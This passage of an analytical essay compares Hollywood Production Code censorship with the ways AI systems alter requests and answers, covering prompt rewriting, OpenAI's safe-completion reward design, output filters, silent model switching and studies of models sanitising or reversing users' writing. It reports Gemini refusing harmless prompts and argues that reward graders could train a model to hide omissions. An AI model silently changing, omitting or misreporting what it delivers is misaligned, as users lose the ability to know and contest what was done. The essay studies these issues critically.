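| "You must use men, not let them use you" | "Don't let people mislead you" |
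| Nietzsche teaches that all life is exploitation, so "exploit yourself" | The price of the wrong way is too great |
| "You must be a master, not a slave" | The same |
| Go to a big city and find opportunities | The same |
| "Use men to get the things you want!" | "Be clean, be strong, defiant, and you will be a success" |

The replacement lines still sound like Kragg because he still sends Lily to the city and wants her to be a master. But he originally wanted her to master men who would otherwise exploit her, and in the new version he seems to want her to master herself. Warner Bros. dubbed the new lines over shots taken from behind Kragg's shoulder, which hid his lips. The studio also changed a later scene in which Kragg sent Lily a volume of Nietzsche to celebrate her success. In the released film, he writes to scold her for choosing the wrong way.

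In the censored version, Lily therefore ignores her teacher's advice instead of following it, which makes her climb look like a personal failing. Other cuts had a similar effect. *Code red alert* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) describes two moments in the uncensored film: Lily's father takes a politician's money in exchange for her, and Lily furiously blames her father for what she has become. Removing the sale was easy to defend on grounds of decency, but that scene also explained why Lily expected men to use her.

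Warner Bros. changed the ending more than once. *I See Dark Theater's Sex, Money and Morals in Pre-Code Hollywood* (2015), which draws on the studio's and censors' files, describes a script in which Lily's husband, the bank's president, dies and she goes free. The studio then filmed an ending in which he may survive and she no longer cares about her jewels. For the released version, it added a meeting where one of the bank's directors reports that the couple gave up everything they had for the bank and that the husband is now a labourer in a Pittsburgh steel mill. Audiences saw this scene a few months after President Roosevelt temporarily closed every bank in the country. The scene was meant to punish Lily for her promiscuity, but it also portrayed the bank as deserving her sacrifice.

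Maltby subtitled his essay on the film "How Joe Breen Made Barbara Stanwyck Atone for Causing the Wall Street Crash". In an extract reproduced by UMSL, he argues that the demand for cleaner films was partly "a displaced expression of anxiety for the economic system". That describes the film's new ending rather well, but it is hard to prove about the reformers, who mostly talked about children and families.

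Senses of Cinema credits the replacement speech to Breen, who was then working for Hays. The Studio Relations Committee, which administered the Code before the PCA, had already suggested other speeches for Kragg. In one that Warner Bros. didn't use, he hopes Lily will marry a good man and have "babies galore". I See a Dark Theater reports Zanuck's March 1933 complaint that altering the lines had lost him "a great value in an important situation". But New York's censors rejected the film as immoral, and the studio could hardly do without New York.

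The substitution reversed Kragg's advice more completely than it did the film's message, because Lily behaves in much the same way whatever he tells her. *Liberty* magazine's reviewer still recommended the film to anybody who doubted that sin pays.

The earlier version surfaced in 2004, when the London Film Festival asked the Library of Congress for a print. Backstage's *'Hidden Film History' Unearthed* credits George Willeman, who looked after the library's nitrate film vaults in Ohio, with noticing that the library held two negatives. Michael Mashon, a curator, watched the longer one and knew within five minutes that it was the uncut film, partly because of a scene about Nietzsche. The uncut film ran about five minutes longer than the released version, and the extra scenes matched a list of deletions in the studio's records.

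Historians knew about Kragg's original speech before anyone found the print. Senses of Cinema takes both texts from a book Mark Vieira published in 1999, five years before the discovery. New York's archives also hold a letter of 19 May 1933 in which Warner Bros. told the state's censors about its "eliminations", as These Amazing Shadows' *Eliminations* (2011) describes. The studio had carefully documented its changes for the censors, but audiences saw only the altered film.

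### Who caused the strike in *Black Fury*

In 1929 three company policemen beat a Pennsylvania miner, John Barkoski, to death. Michael Musmanno, a state legislator, wrote a story based on the killing because he wanted to abolish the Coal and Iron Police, private forces that the mine owners paid and the state commissioned. In his story the owners plan to plant an agitator among the miners to provoke a strike that will cancel the existing contract.

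Warner Bros. turned the story into *Black Fury* (1935), with Paul Muni as the miner Joe Radek. A detective agency plants the agitator so that it can sell guards to the owners during a strike. The owners hire the guards reluctantly, and one owner warns the agency not to abuse the miners. Radek barricades himself in the mine with explosives until the men get their old contract back. The film still shows a guard killing a miner, but it makes the owners victims of the agency's scheme, along with their workers.

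The writers shifted the blame away from the owners without the owners having to demand it. Muni had read Musmanno's manuscript in January 1934 and objected that it smacked of propaganda. He also expected trouble with censors. That June, the screenwriter Abem Finkel told Musmanno that nobody would accept the story if the owners were the villains. Musmanno himself had suggested making the agitator an agent of the detective agency. The writers had already made the change when the National Coal Association complained to Breen in late August. Breen then advised Warner Bros. to show the miners as fairly treated.

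This was the anticipatory self-censorship that Serling later described in television. Musmanno probably thought he had to compromise to get a film made at all. But who was responsible for violence in the coalfields was a political question, and the writers changed the answer to fit what they thought a studio and its censors would accept.

Even the people applying the Code disagreed about the finished film. According to TCM's *Black Fury*, Hays thought it broke the rules on criminal behaviour, while Breen defended it as "a fine social document".

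### Softened criticism in *Wild Boys of the Road*

It is harder to say who softened *Wild Boys of the Road* (1933), another Warner Bros. film, in which teenagers leave home during the Depression and ride freight trains in search of work. The historian Gregory Black writes in *Censorship* (1991) that the original script harshly criticised the collapse of the American economic system, and that the Code would not allow such radical commentary. William Troy, reviewing the film for *The Nation*, compared it with a Soviet film about homeless children. He found the conditions in the American film "considerably softened" and complained that it ignored the obstacles to these children rejoining society. In the final scenes, a kindly judge sitting beneath the emblem of Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration promises to help them.

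Black blames the censorship system for much of the difference, but he quotes no objection from the office to this script. He also argues that Hays could not yet force studios to change their scripts in 1933. The Warner brothers supported Roosevelt and may have wanted a hopeful judge without prompting, and the finished film would look the same either way.

The evidence is better for *Gabriel Over the White House*, which MGM released the same year. It is about a lazy president who reforms after a car accident and takes drastic action against unemployment. Hays, a former Republican cabinet member, saw it as an attack on his party. His office asked that characters who wanted reform say it could only be achieved through "constitutional government". MGM ignored many of the office's requests at first, but eventually cut scenes calling for revolution. It also cut a speech in which the president accepts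 a cake from a bakers' association and calls it a symbol of returning prosperity. The speech contained nothing indecent, but it mocked how real politicians had responded to the Depression.

### The racial clause

The Code made one political judgement openly by prohibiting "miscegenation", which it defined as sexual relationships between white and Black people. The industry's 1927 list had included the same ban, and it remained in the Code until 1956. In 1930 about thirty states also prohibited interracial marriage, so many of the white officials and executives who applied the clause probably thought it uncontroversial, but they had not asked Black Americans. A gatekeeper who relies on near-universal agreement has to decide whose views to count.

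Because the clause was public, people could oppose it by name, but nobody watching a particular film could see where it had been applied. In 1934 Breen's office objected to Universal's *Imitation of Life*, in which a Black woman's light-skinned daughter tries to pass as white. The daughter's appearance implied that some of her Black and white ancestors had had children together. In the finished film, her mother explains that the girl's father was a very light-skinned Black man, which places any white ancestor in an earlier generation.

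Breen also made demands that went beyond the clause. Fritz Lang, who had fled Nazi Germany, planned *Fury* (1936) as a film against lynching. Black reports that Breen told MGM the film could not deal with racial prejudice or criticise Southern law officers. The Code did restrict how films portrayed the law, but it had no rule against showing racial prejudice. Most victims of lynching in the United States were Black, but the mob in *Fury* goes after a white man, played by Spencer Tracy. Serling's Emmett Till plays later replaced their Black victim in a similar way.

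### Foreign markets and *Three Comrades*

The Code required films to treat other countries' citizens, history and institutions fairly. The association also had a more commercial, unwritten policy that studios should avoid films that might lose the industry a foreign market. The German government made such a loss a serious threat with rules adopted in 1932, which let it deny import permits to a company that had made an anti-German film, even if the company had shown the film only in other countries.

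MGM was one of three large American companies still doing business in Germany when it adapted Erich Maria Remarque's novel *Three Comrades* in 1938. The novel follows three German veterans of the First World War and a woman with tuberculosis. One of the men dies in political violence before Hitler takes power. F. Scott Fitzgerald worked on a script that made the Nazi threat clear.

Breen proposed moving the story back to the years just after the war, so audiences would not connect the violence with the Nazis. MGM set most of the film around 1920 and removed references to the Nazis and their persecution of Jews. Breen also suggested turning the thugs into communists, but the producer, Joseph Mankiewicz, refused. In the released film, a thug still shoots one of the friends. The audience sees Germans fighting in the streets over politics but learns almost nothing about what either side believes.

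Historians disagree about how to interpret changes like these. Ben Urwand argued in *The Collaboration: Hollywood's Pact with Hitler* (2013) that the studios actively collaborated with the Nazi government to protect their business. He used both German and American records, and emphasised the influence of Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles, who pressed studios to cut or abandon films. Thomas Doherty's *Hollywood and Hitler, 1933–1939*, published the same year, also described Gyssling's lobbying and the studios' timidity, but attributed the timidity to commercial caution, Breen's office and a public that wanted to stay out of European conflicts.

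Doherty called Urwand's accusation slanderous and ahistorical. He thought it judged the studios by what people learned later about the Nazis, and unfairly applied a word associated with wartime collaborators. He also gave more weight to Hollywood's opposition to Hitler, which included an Anti-Nazi League founded in 1936 and Warner Bros.' *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* (1939). Urwand's defenders can reply that people could know about the persecution of Jews at the time. American film companies had dismissed Jewish employees in Germany under pressure from the regime.

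Both historians describe studios changing films to avoid offending Germany, and the evidence for this is strong. The evidence for a "pact" is weaker, partly because the association tried to please other governments too. In 1934 Breen warned Warner Bros. that *Madame du Barry*, a comedy about the mistress of Louis XV, could cause "serious controversy with France". But treating Germany like other countries had worse consequences, because the subject that offended Germany was Nazi violence.

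### Does alteration hide a judgement better than refusal?

These cases suggest an argument that alteration hides values better than refusal does:

1. When a gatekeeper refuses a work, people find out and can argue about the decision.
2. When a gatekeeper alters a work, people take the result for the author's own view.
3. People can't challenge a judgement if they don't know anyone made it.

*Black Fury* is unusually good evidence about refusal, because censors threatened to ban a film that its makers had already softened. New York's board wanted Warner Bros. to cut the killing of the miner, and Maryland and Chicago also delayed the film. Musmanno promised to sue if anyone cut it. Newspapers covered the dispute, New York passed the film without cuts in early April 1935, and Maryland and Chicago followed within weeks. Cinemas advertised it with "See it while you can!" The decision to spare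 the mine owners had caused no public fight, because Musmanno and Finkel had made it in private letters.

Refusals can be private too. In 1934 the PCA rejected MGM's plan to film James M. Cain's *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, and people who never heard of the plan could not protest. MGM's abandonment of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about an American dictatorship, caused a controversy in 1936, but Lewis was a Nobel laureate who could tell the newspapers that Hays had banned it. So a refusal exposes a judgement only if the people affected hear about it. Cinema audiences usually didn't hear about rejected films, whereas someone whose own request is refused always knows.

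*Madame du Barry* gives some support to the claim that people mistake an edited work for the author's own view. Breen removed most of the bedroom scenes from what had been a bedroom farce. New York's board still rejected the film, and Hays won it over with a new prologue that told audiences to ponder the story in light of the French Revolution. The *New York Times* reviewer complained that the film never made clear what the king and Du Barry were to each other. The censors had created that gap, but the reviewer blamed the star, Dolores Del Rio, and wanted "the privilege of wringing Miss Del Rio's lovely neck".

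But experienced critics could often recognise the office's influence. Otis Ferguson, reviewing *Fury* in *The New Republic*, described the film as an attempt to make "love, lynching and the Hays office come out even". Critics also noticed the politics of *Black Fury*. Andre Sennwald of the *New York Times* approvingly called it a "conservative propaganda picture", while the *Daily Worker*, a communist newspaper, called Musmanno a "labor betrayer". Both recognised the film's values, but they couldn't see that Musmanno had begun with guilty owners and changed the story to get it made. The edit hid who had made the judgement, and why, more than the judgement itself.

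Because Hollywood published the Code, people could also challenge its censorship without knowing about individual edits. *The Nation* asked in 1934 what films had left if they could not interpret morals, manners, economics or politics. Worth Tippy, of the Federal Council of Churches, had wanted some control of films but soon objected that the Code neglected films' right to portray "vested evils and entrenched privilege". Ben Ray Redman wrote in *The Saturday Review of Literature* in 1938 that the system looked moral but was "purely commercial" at heart.

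A reader of *The Nation* could oppose the Code in general and still not know whether it had shaped the cobbler's speech in *Baby Face*. The unwritten policies were even harder to oppose, because a studio could explain the missing Nazis in *Three Comrades* as a decision about when to set a love story. Somebody usually has to compare versions to identify a hidden value judgement, as Mashon did with the two prints and as researchers now do when they look for political slant in AI edits.

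The argument is therefore strongest when the people affected would learn of a refusal, the rule behind the edit is unpublished, and no earlier version is available. Even then, an altered work may convey more of its author's message than a refused one. Breen persuaded Samuel Goldwyn to tone down *Dead End* (1937), a film about a New York slum, and to make the contrast between rich and poor less emphatic. He then recommended it to New York's censors as a "strong plea for slum elimination". Black, usually a severe critic of Breen's office, is surprised by how much social criticism survived. Musmanno also gained something from his compromise. He showed *Black Fury* to Pennsylvania's legislators, who outlawed the companies' private police in June 1935, and he publicly credited the film with the vote.

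## How AI systems come to alter what they are asked for

Breen's staff took up to 72 hours to read a film script and send the studio their objections. An AI system can alter an answer in seconds, before anyone has read it. People still write the rules, but software applies them and can do so at several points between the user's request and the reply. Where the change happens largely determines how much the user can find out about it.

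### Rewriting the request

A company can have one model rewrite the user's request before another model acts on it. The second model may then follow its instructions perfectly, even though they no longer quite match what the user asked for. The online shop in OpenAI's example got a similar effect by placing its own instructions ahead of the customer's message.

Image generators made this practice well known. In 2023 OpenAI connected its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, which rewrote each user's request as a description for DALL·E 3 to draw. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the rewriting helped people prompt the generator more effectively and made their prompts comply with the company's guidelines, for instance by removing the names of public figures.

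The Decoder published ChatGPT's instructions for this job. After removing a name, ChatGPT also had to avoid any title that might identify the person, so "president" became "politician" and "Pope" became "religious figure". It had to replace an artist's name with a description of the artist's style, or delete the name if the artist was unknown. Someone who asked for a picture of a particular pope could therefore get an anonymous clergyman, and nothing in the picture would show that a rule was responsible.

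OpenAI also used rewriting to change who appeared in the pictures. In an early trial, DALL·E 3 drew mostly white, young and female people, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to ask for more diverse people. This choice was contestable, and it was hidden from users who didn't know about the rewriting. But without the rewriting, the generator would still have determined who appeared, because a picture of "a doctor" has to show someone of a particular age, sex and race.

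Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 to software developers with rewriting switched on by default, and returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture. A developer could compare it with the original prompt, much as Heifetz compared the Regents exam with her own book. The developer's customers could see the rewritten prompt only if the developer chose to show it.

Google had a similar aim for its Gemini chatbot and got into trouble over it in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War, for example, received pictures of racially diverse ones. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, conceded that some of the pictures were inaccurate or even offensive. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature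 overcorrected for diversity* reports the two causes he gave. Google's efforts to show a range of people hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

That explanation doesn't show that Gemini rewrote prompts as ChatGPT did, since training could have produced the same pictures. Users noticed quickly because they knew what the soldiers should have looked like. They would have found it much harder to detect the same preference in pictures of imaginary office workers.

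These rules for DALL·E 3 are now out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* advertise the December 2025 image model as following instructions precisely, but do not say whether ChatGPT still rewrites the prompt first.

### Training a model to give partial answers

Rewriting a text leaves two versions that somebody could compare. A model that has learned to prefer milder answers may never produce the fuller one, in which case there is no earlier version to find, as with the television plays that nobody wrote.

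The best-documented example is safe-completion, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025 and, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), used in all the GPT-5 models. Earlier models, such as o3, had learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on how harmful it seemed. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two versions of the fireworks question mentioned earlier. In one, the user told o3 to "determine" the current, battery type, wire length and resistance needed to ignite the material from 25 metres away. o3 treated this as an engineering problem and supplied the figures. When the user asked for the same information but began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 replied only that it couldn't help.

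The new wording had changed what o3 inferred about the user's purpose, but it hadn't limited what a dangerous person could do with the answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that somebody asking about fireworks might be preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives, and a model often can't tell which. They therefore want the model to consider what its answer would make possible. They argue that refusing every question about dangerous organisms would block a lot of legitimate teaching and research, while answering in full could help somebody make a weapon.

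In the first stage of training, OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and writes an answer. Another model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in front of it. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response:

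- A direct answer deals with the whole request, if the request is harmless.
- A safe-completion gives general guidance without practical details, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it.
- A refusal with redirection politely declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, if the model can't safely help with any part of the request.

OpenAI writes separate policies for subjects such as erotica, privacy and illegal activity. It rewrote the illegal activity policy to suit the new method. The test is now whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user wants instructions for it. This means the model can answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques. But if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the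 policy would otherwise allow.

In the second stage, the model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely in future. Two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer fully follows the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, *h*, can be high for either of two reasons. The answer may do what the user wanted, or it may help indirectly, through relevant alternatives and a "transparent, well-reasoned" refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores:

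*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous in full detail. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer that states what it leaves out | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

If OpenAI averaged the scores instead, the unsafe answer would score about 0.48, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 0.55. Multiplying them prevents high helpfulness from making up for a serious violation. It also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal, which is perfectly safe but earns little.

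### OpenAI's comparison with refusal

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. It compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and compared two smaller experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Each model answered every prompt four times, and another model graded the answers.

The experimental model with safe-completion training gave safe answers more often than its refusal-trained counterpart on prompts whose purpose was unclear. The two were about equally safe on other prompts, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by nine percentage points on the unclear prompts and ten on the malicious ones, but that comparison is less informative about the method because the two models differed in many other ways.

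GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, the graders rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where the experimental model improved by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is partly because a bare refusal scores 1 on OpenAI's scale, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two without telling the user anything more about the subject. But human reviewers also favoured safe-completion when they compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the experimental model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and its counterpart's in 30 per cent, and rated the two about equally safe.

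The fireworks example doesn't show that delivering a changed answer is better than declining openly. GPT-5's reply begins with an apology and supplies none of the figures the user wanted, though it offers to draw up a circuit template without numbers. Refusing both versions would also have avoided o3's inconsistency. The example does count against deciding how to respond based on the user's apparent purpose, and it shows that a refusal can be more useful than "I can't help with that".

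### Would a grader notice a silent omission?

GPT-5's reply told the user what it was leaving out, and the helpfulness score is supposed to reward that openness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) still described safe-completion as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and answering cautiously where possible. OpenAI evidently intends users to see that something has been omitted.

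Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether training reliably produces this result, so what follows is inference from the design. The grading models receive only the request and the final answer. An omission can't lower the safety score, since missing information does no harm under the policy. It lowers the helpfulness score only if the grader detects it. Omissions are easy to detect with the fireworks question, which lists the details the user wants, but much harder with an open question such as "How does this reaction work?", as in the chemistry teacher's case.

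Suppose the partial answer in the table had left out the same details with no notice of the omission. A grader who noticed might reduce *h* from 0.60 to 0.40, and training would discourage hiding omissions. A grader who thought the answer was complete might raise *h* to 0.80, and training would encourage it. Training could therefore produce a model that hides its omissions even if nobody wanted one.

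The problem may be small. The examples in the first stage of training teach the model to refuse openly. The human reviewers compared two answers side by side, so they had a better chance of spotting a gap than an ordinary user with only one. OpenAI may also have told the graders that set the rewards to look for unannounced gaps, but it did not publish their instructions. The published helpfulness instructions, for the graders in its evaluation, distinguish between partial and full answers without asking whether the user was told that an answer was partial.

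### Criticising and revising a draft

A model can also edit its own work. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic chose the principles and trained later versions of the model on the rewritten answers. Users see neither the drafts nor the criticism. Most of the revising happens during training, where the model learns to give something like the revised answer straight away.

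Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, can do something similar during a conversation. Yuan and colleagues print part of GPT-5's reasoning about the fireworks question. In it, GPT-5 notes that the user wants highly actionable instructions, considers what it could safely offer, and decides against giving specific currents or resistances. Breen did much the same for scripts in his letters, but the producers read those letters. A chatbot's user can read the model's reasoning only if the company displays it. Otherwise, the user learns what the model decided to leave out only if the reply mentions it.

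### Filtering the output

Companies can also check a finished answer with separate software. DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures even when the prompt didn't name them, so rewriting prompts wasn't enough, and OpenAI added a filter to remove those pictures afterwards. The company sets the filter's rules too, but the filter can mistakenly remove an answer that the model was right to give.

A filter refuses if it withholds the whole answer and displays a notice. It alters the answer if it removes a passage and delivers the rest, and the user may not know unless the filter marks the gap. The checks on biology and cybersecurity requests that OpenAI described when it introduced GPT-5.6 work in the first way. If the software flags a request or response, the user sees a message that an additional check is running. The answer then either continues or is replaced by the words "This content can't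 be shown".

The user can tell from the notice that OpenAI withheld something, but not which passage caused the problem. OpenAI says the notice doesn't mean the user broke its rules. Many risky-looking requests in a short period can also trigger checks on everything the account sends, including unrelated questions. The user may be able to retry with a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models without telling the user.

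### Sending the request to another model

That promise followed an argument the year before over switching models without telling users. GPT-5 had launched with a router, software that decides which of several models should answer a message. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send conversations showing "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

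Later that month, users who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models message by message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder observed that this covered far more than acute distress. ChatGPT would name the model if asked, but users would think to ask only if they already suspected a switch. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides".

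For those subscribers, the switch came close to meeting all three tests for silent alteration. They cared which model answered, and OpenAI's rule had overridden their choice. OpenAI had given notice in a general announcement, as Puffin had on its copyright page, but neither told people when a change affected what they were reading. ChatGPT could have displayed the name of the model without saying why it had changed, so the silence wasn't needed to spare distressed people from hearing that software had classified them as distressed.

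On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, which it said handled them as well as the slower reasoning model. That December it stopped automatically switching free users and those on its cheapest plan to a reasoning model for difficult questions, which was a separate use of the router. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI doesn't mention switching models in its May 2026 account, so it is unclear whether the router still handles sensitive conversations. The company describes training ChatGPT to recognise danger that builds gradually, including across separate chats. In rare, serious cases involving suicide, self-harm or violence, a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can later use to adjust how cautiously it responds. In OpenAI's tests, these summaries made GPT-5.5 Instant's responses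 substantially safer when the warning signs were spread over several chats.

The summaries may also make an answer more guarded because of something from a previous conversation. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. OpenAI's announcement does not mention letting users read or correct the summaries.

A user's age can also change what they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT for people under 18 that reduces content such as graphic material and romantic or violent role-play. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it assumes they are under 18, so some adults get the milder version by mistake. Since January 2026, adults can check in their settings whether these safeguards apply and prove their age with a selfie. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off some of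 the content protections, but the teenager can't.

Anthropic used both open and hidden methods in Claude Fable 5. The system visibly passed some biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, but Fortune (2026) reported that the system initially limited its help with AI development without telling the user.

### The film *Together*

In all these cases, the company that runs the AI system decides what to change, or lets a customer decide. AI can also carry out somebody else's censorship. In September 2025 the distributor Hishow showed the Australian horror film *Together* in mainland China with a brief wedding scene altered so that one of the two grooms had a woman's face. Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025) describes the edit as probably involving AI, and The Independent's *Gay couple in Dave Franco and Alison Brie film digitally changed*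 also describes the use of AI as reported rather than confirmed. Same-sex relationships are legal in China but have no legal recognition.

If Hishow did use AI, the software probably did what its operator wanted. The alteration affected the film-makers and the audience, who had given the software no instructions. Even if a developer made its chatbot disclose every omission, that would not prevent this use of AI.

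Face swapping also removed an obstacle that earlier censors faced. Warner Bros. had to dub the cobbler's new speech in *Baby Face* over shots from behind him. A face swap can keep the original shot, the other actors and the timing, so the audience has no gap or awkward camera angle to notice.

Some people at a screening on 12 September noticed the edit anyway, but according to Bloomberg, many viewers found out only when social media users compared the scene with the original. The film's global distributor, Neon, said it had not approved the edit and demanded that Hishow stop distributing the altered version. PinkNews' *Horror film Together pulled from Chinese cinemas after ‘unauthorised’ editing* (2025) reported that the film was then withdrawn, so Chinese cinemas had neither version.

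## Measurements of alteration by language models

Viewers of *Together* could compare the altered scene with the original, but researchers have no original to compare with a language model's output in an ordinary chat. The simplest solution is to give the model a finished text, ask it to do a small task with that text, and compare the result with the original.

### Taboo language in paraphrases

In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues measured how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, alters offensive sentences when it paraphrases them. They collected 599 expressions from slang dictionaries and similar sources, including racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that used them. They then had the model paraphrase each sentence three times. The instruction was only "Paraphrase the following sentence", with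 no mention of tone.

The model refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, about one in 300. Refusals alone would suggest that it hardly interfered. To find out what happened to the other sentences, Ferrara and colleagues recruited ten native English speakers who had taught or researched linguistics. They rated originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale without knowing which were which, and their ratings covered 2,269 sentences.

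| Level of the original | Average change in level | Paraphrases at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (4) | −1.7 | 15.6% |
| Derogatory (3) | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Informal (2) | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 | 87.1% |

Inconsistent rating would produce some of this pattern even if the model had changed nothing, because ratings at either end of the scale can only move towards the middle. But it should also raise about as many ratings as it lowers, and a statistical test firmly ruled out an even split.

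One original is a question about HIV that opens with a homophobic slur as a greeting. The paraphrases began "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". The original reads like a letter to an advice column, and the greeting could have been a joke between the writer and the columnist. One paraphrase changed only the slur and kept the crude description of oral sex, so the model softened the language inconsistently.

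Ferrara and colleagues relied on raters and did not study users, so they could not find out whether users minded the changes. Someone summarising complaints for an employer might want the slurs removed, while a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue would not. The study also had no comparison with human paraphrasers, and many people would also hesitate to repeat a slur. GPT-4o-mini is old by now, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

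### Sanitising and homogenising

GPT-4o-mini was sanitising the sentences, making them less offensive or risky. Language models also homogenise writing, making different people's work more alike, whether or not it was objectionable. A model that turns an angry rant into a tidy paragraph does both, so one edited text may not show which tendency is responsible. Inoffensive writing is a better test of homogenising because it contains little to sanitise.

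*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and language models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote their drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each revised the draft after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

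The researchers made the comparison partly with embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content should get similar lists, so the lists can be treated as positions on a map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further and in much the same direction, into an area that contained no student essays. The shift was largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay, but it persisted when they had to fix only the grammar.

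Embeddings also reflect style, though, and the models changed the style a great deal. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. Removing the "I" and the anecdotes from an essay would probably change its embedding even if its argument survived. The distances are therefore good evidence that the models rewrote too much, but weaker evidence that they changed the students' arguments.

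One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready and dropped the "perhaps". The conclusion no longer follows from the reason, so the change looks more like a mistake than a bias toward self-driving cars.

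Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models the expert's comments on the argument along with the instruction to fix only grammar. They also tried leaving the comments out and found more homogenising without them, even though the comments might have encouraged the models to change too much.

The models' choice of words suggests that sanitising was not the main reason for the changes. In the general revisions, positive words became 37 to 54 per cent more common, but negative words also became 24 to 38 per cent more common. If the models had mainly been sanitising, negative words should have become rarer.

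Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with 100 Americans, who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then judged which side each essay took. The share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people without access.

The researchers randomly assigned access to a chatbot, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write their essay, in which case some of those essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect, because 12 of the 55 chose not to have the chatbot write any of their essay.

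The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. They seem to have accepted the loss of voice in exchange for convenience. It doesn't follow that they would also have accepted a change to their argument, since they may not have realised that it had changed.

### Posts that change sides

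*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's general style moves opinions in systematic directions, which makes it matter more politically than if the shifts were random. The study tested nine models from five families, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 13 contested topics. The models had to improve people's social media posts, or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". Software then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

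The models largely pushed in the same directions as one another, for instance towards feminism and gun control and away from the death penalty. Some edits went far enough to reverse a post's apparent stance. The table shows how often that happened with GPT-5.6 Luna and with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model:

| Topic | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against |
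|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.6% | 31.6% | 0.2% |
| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19.3% |

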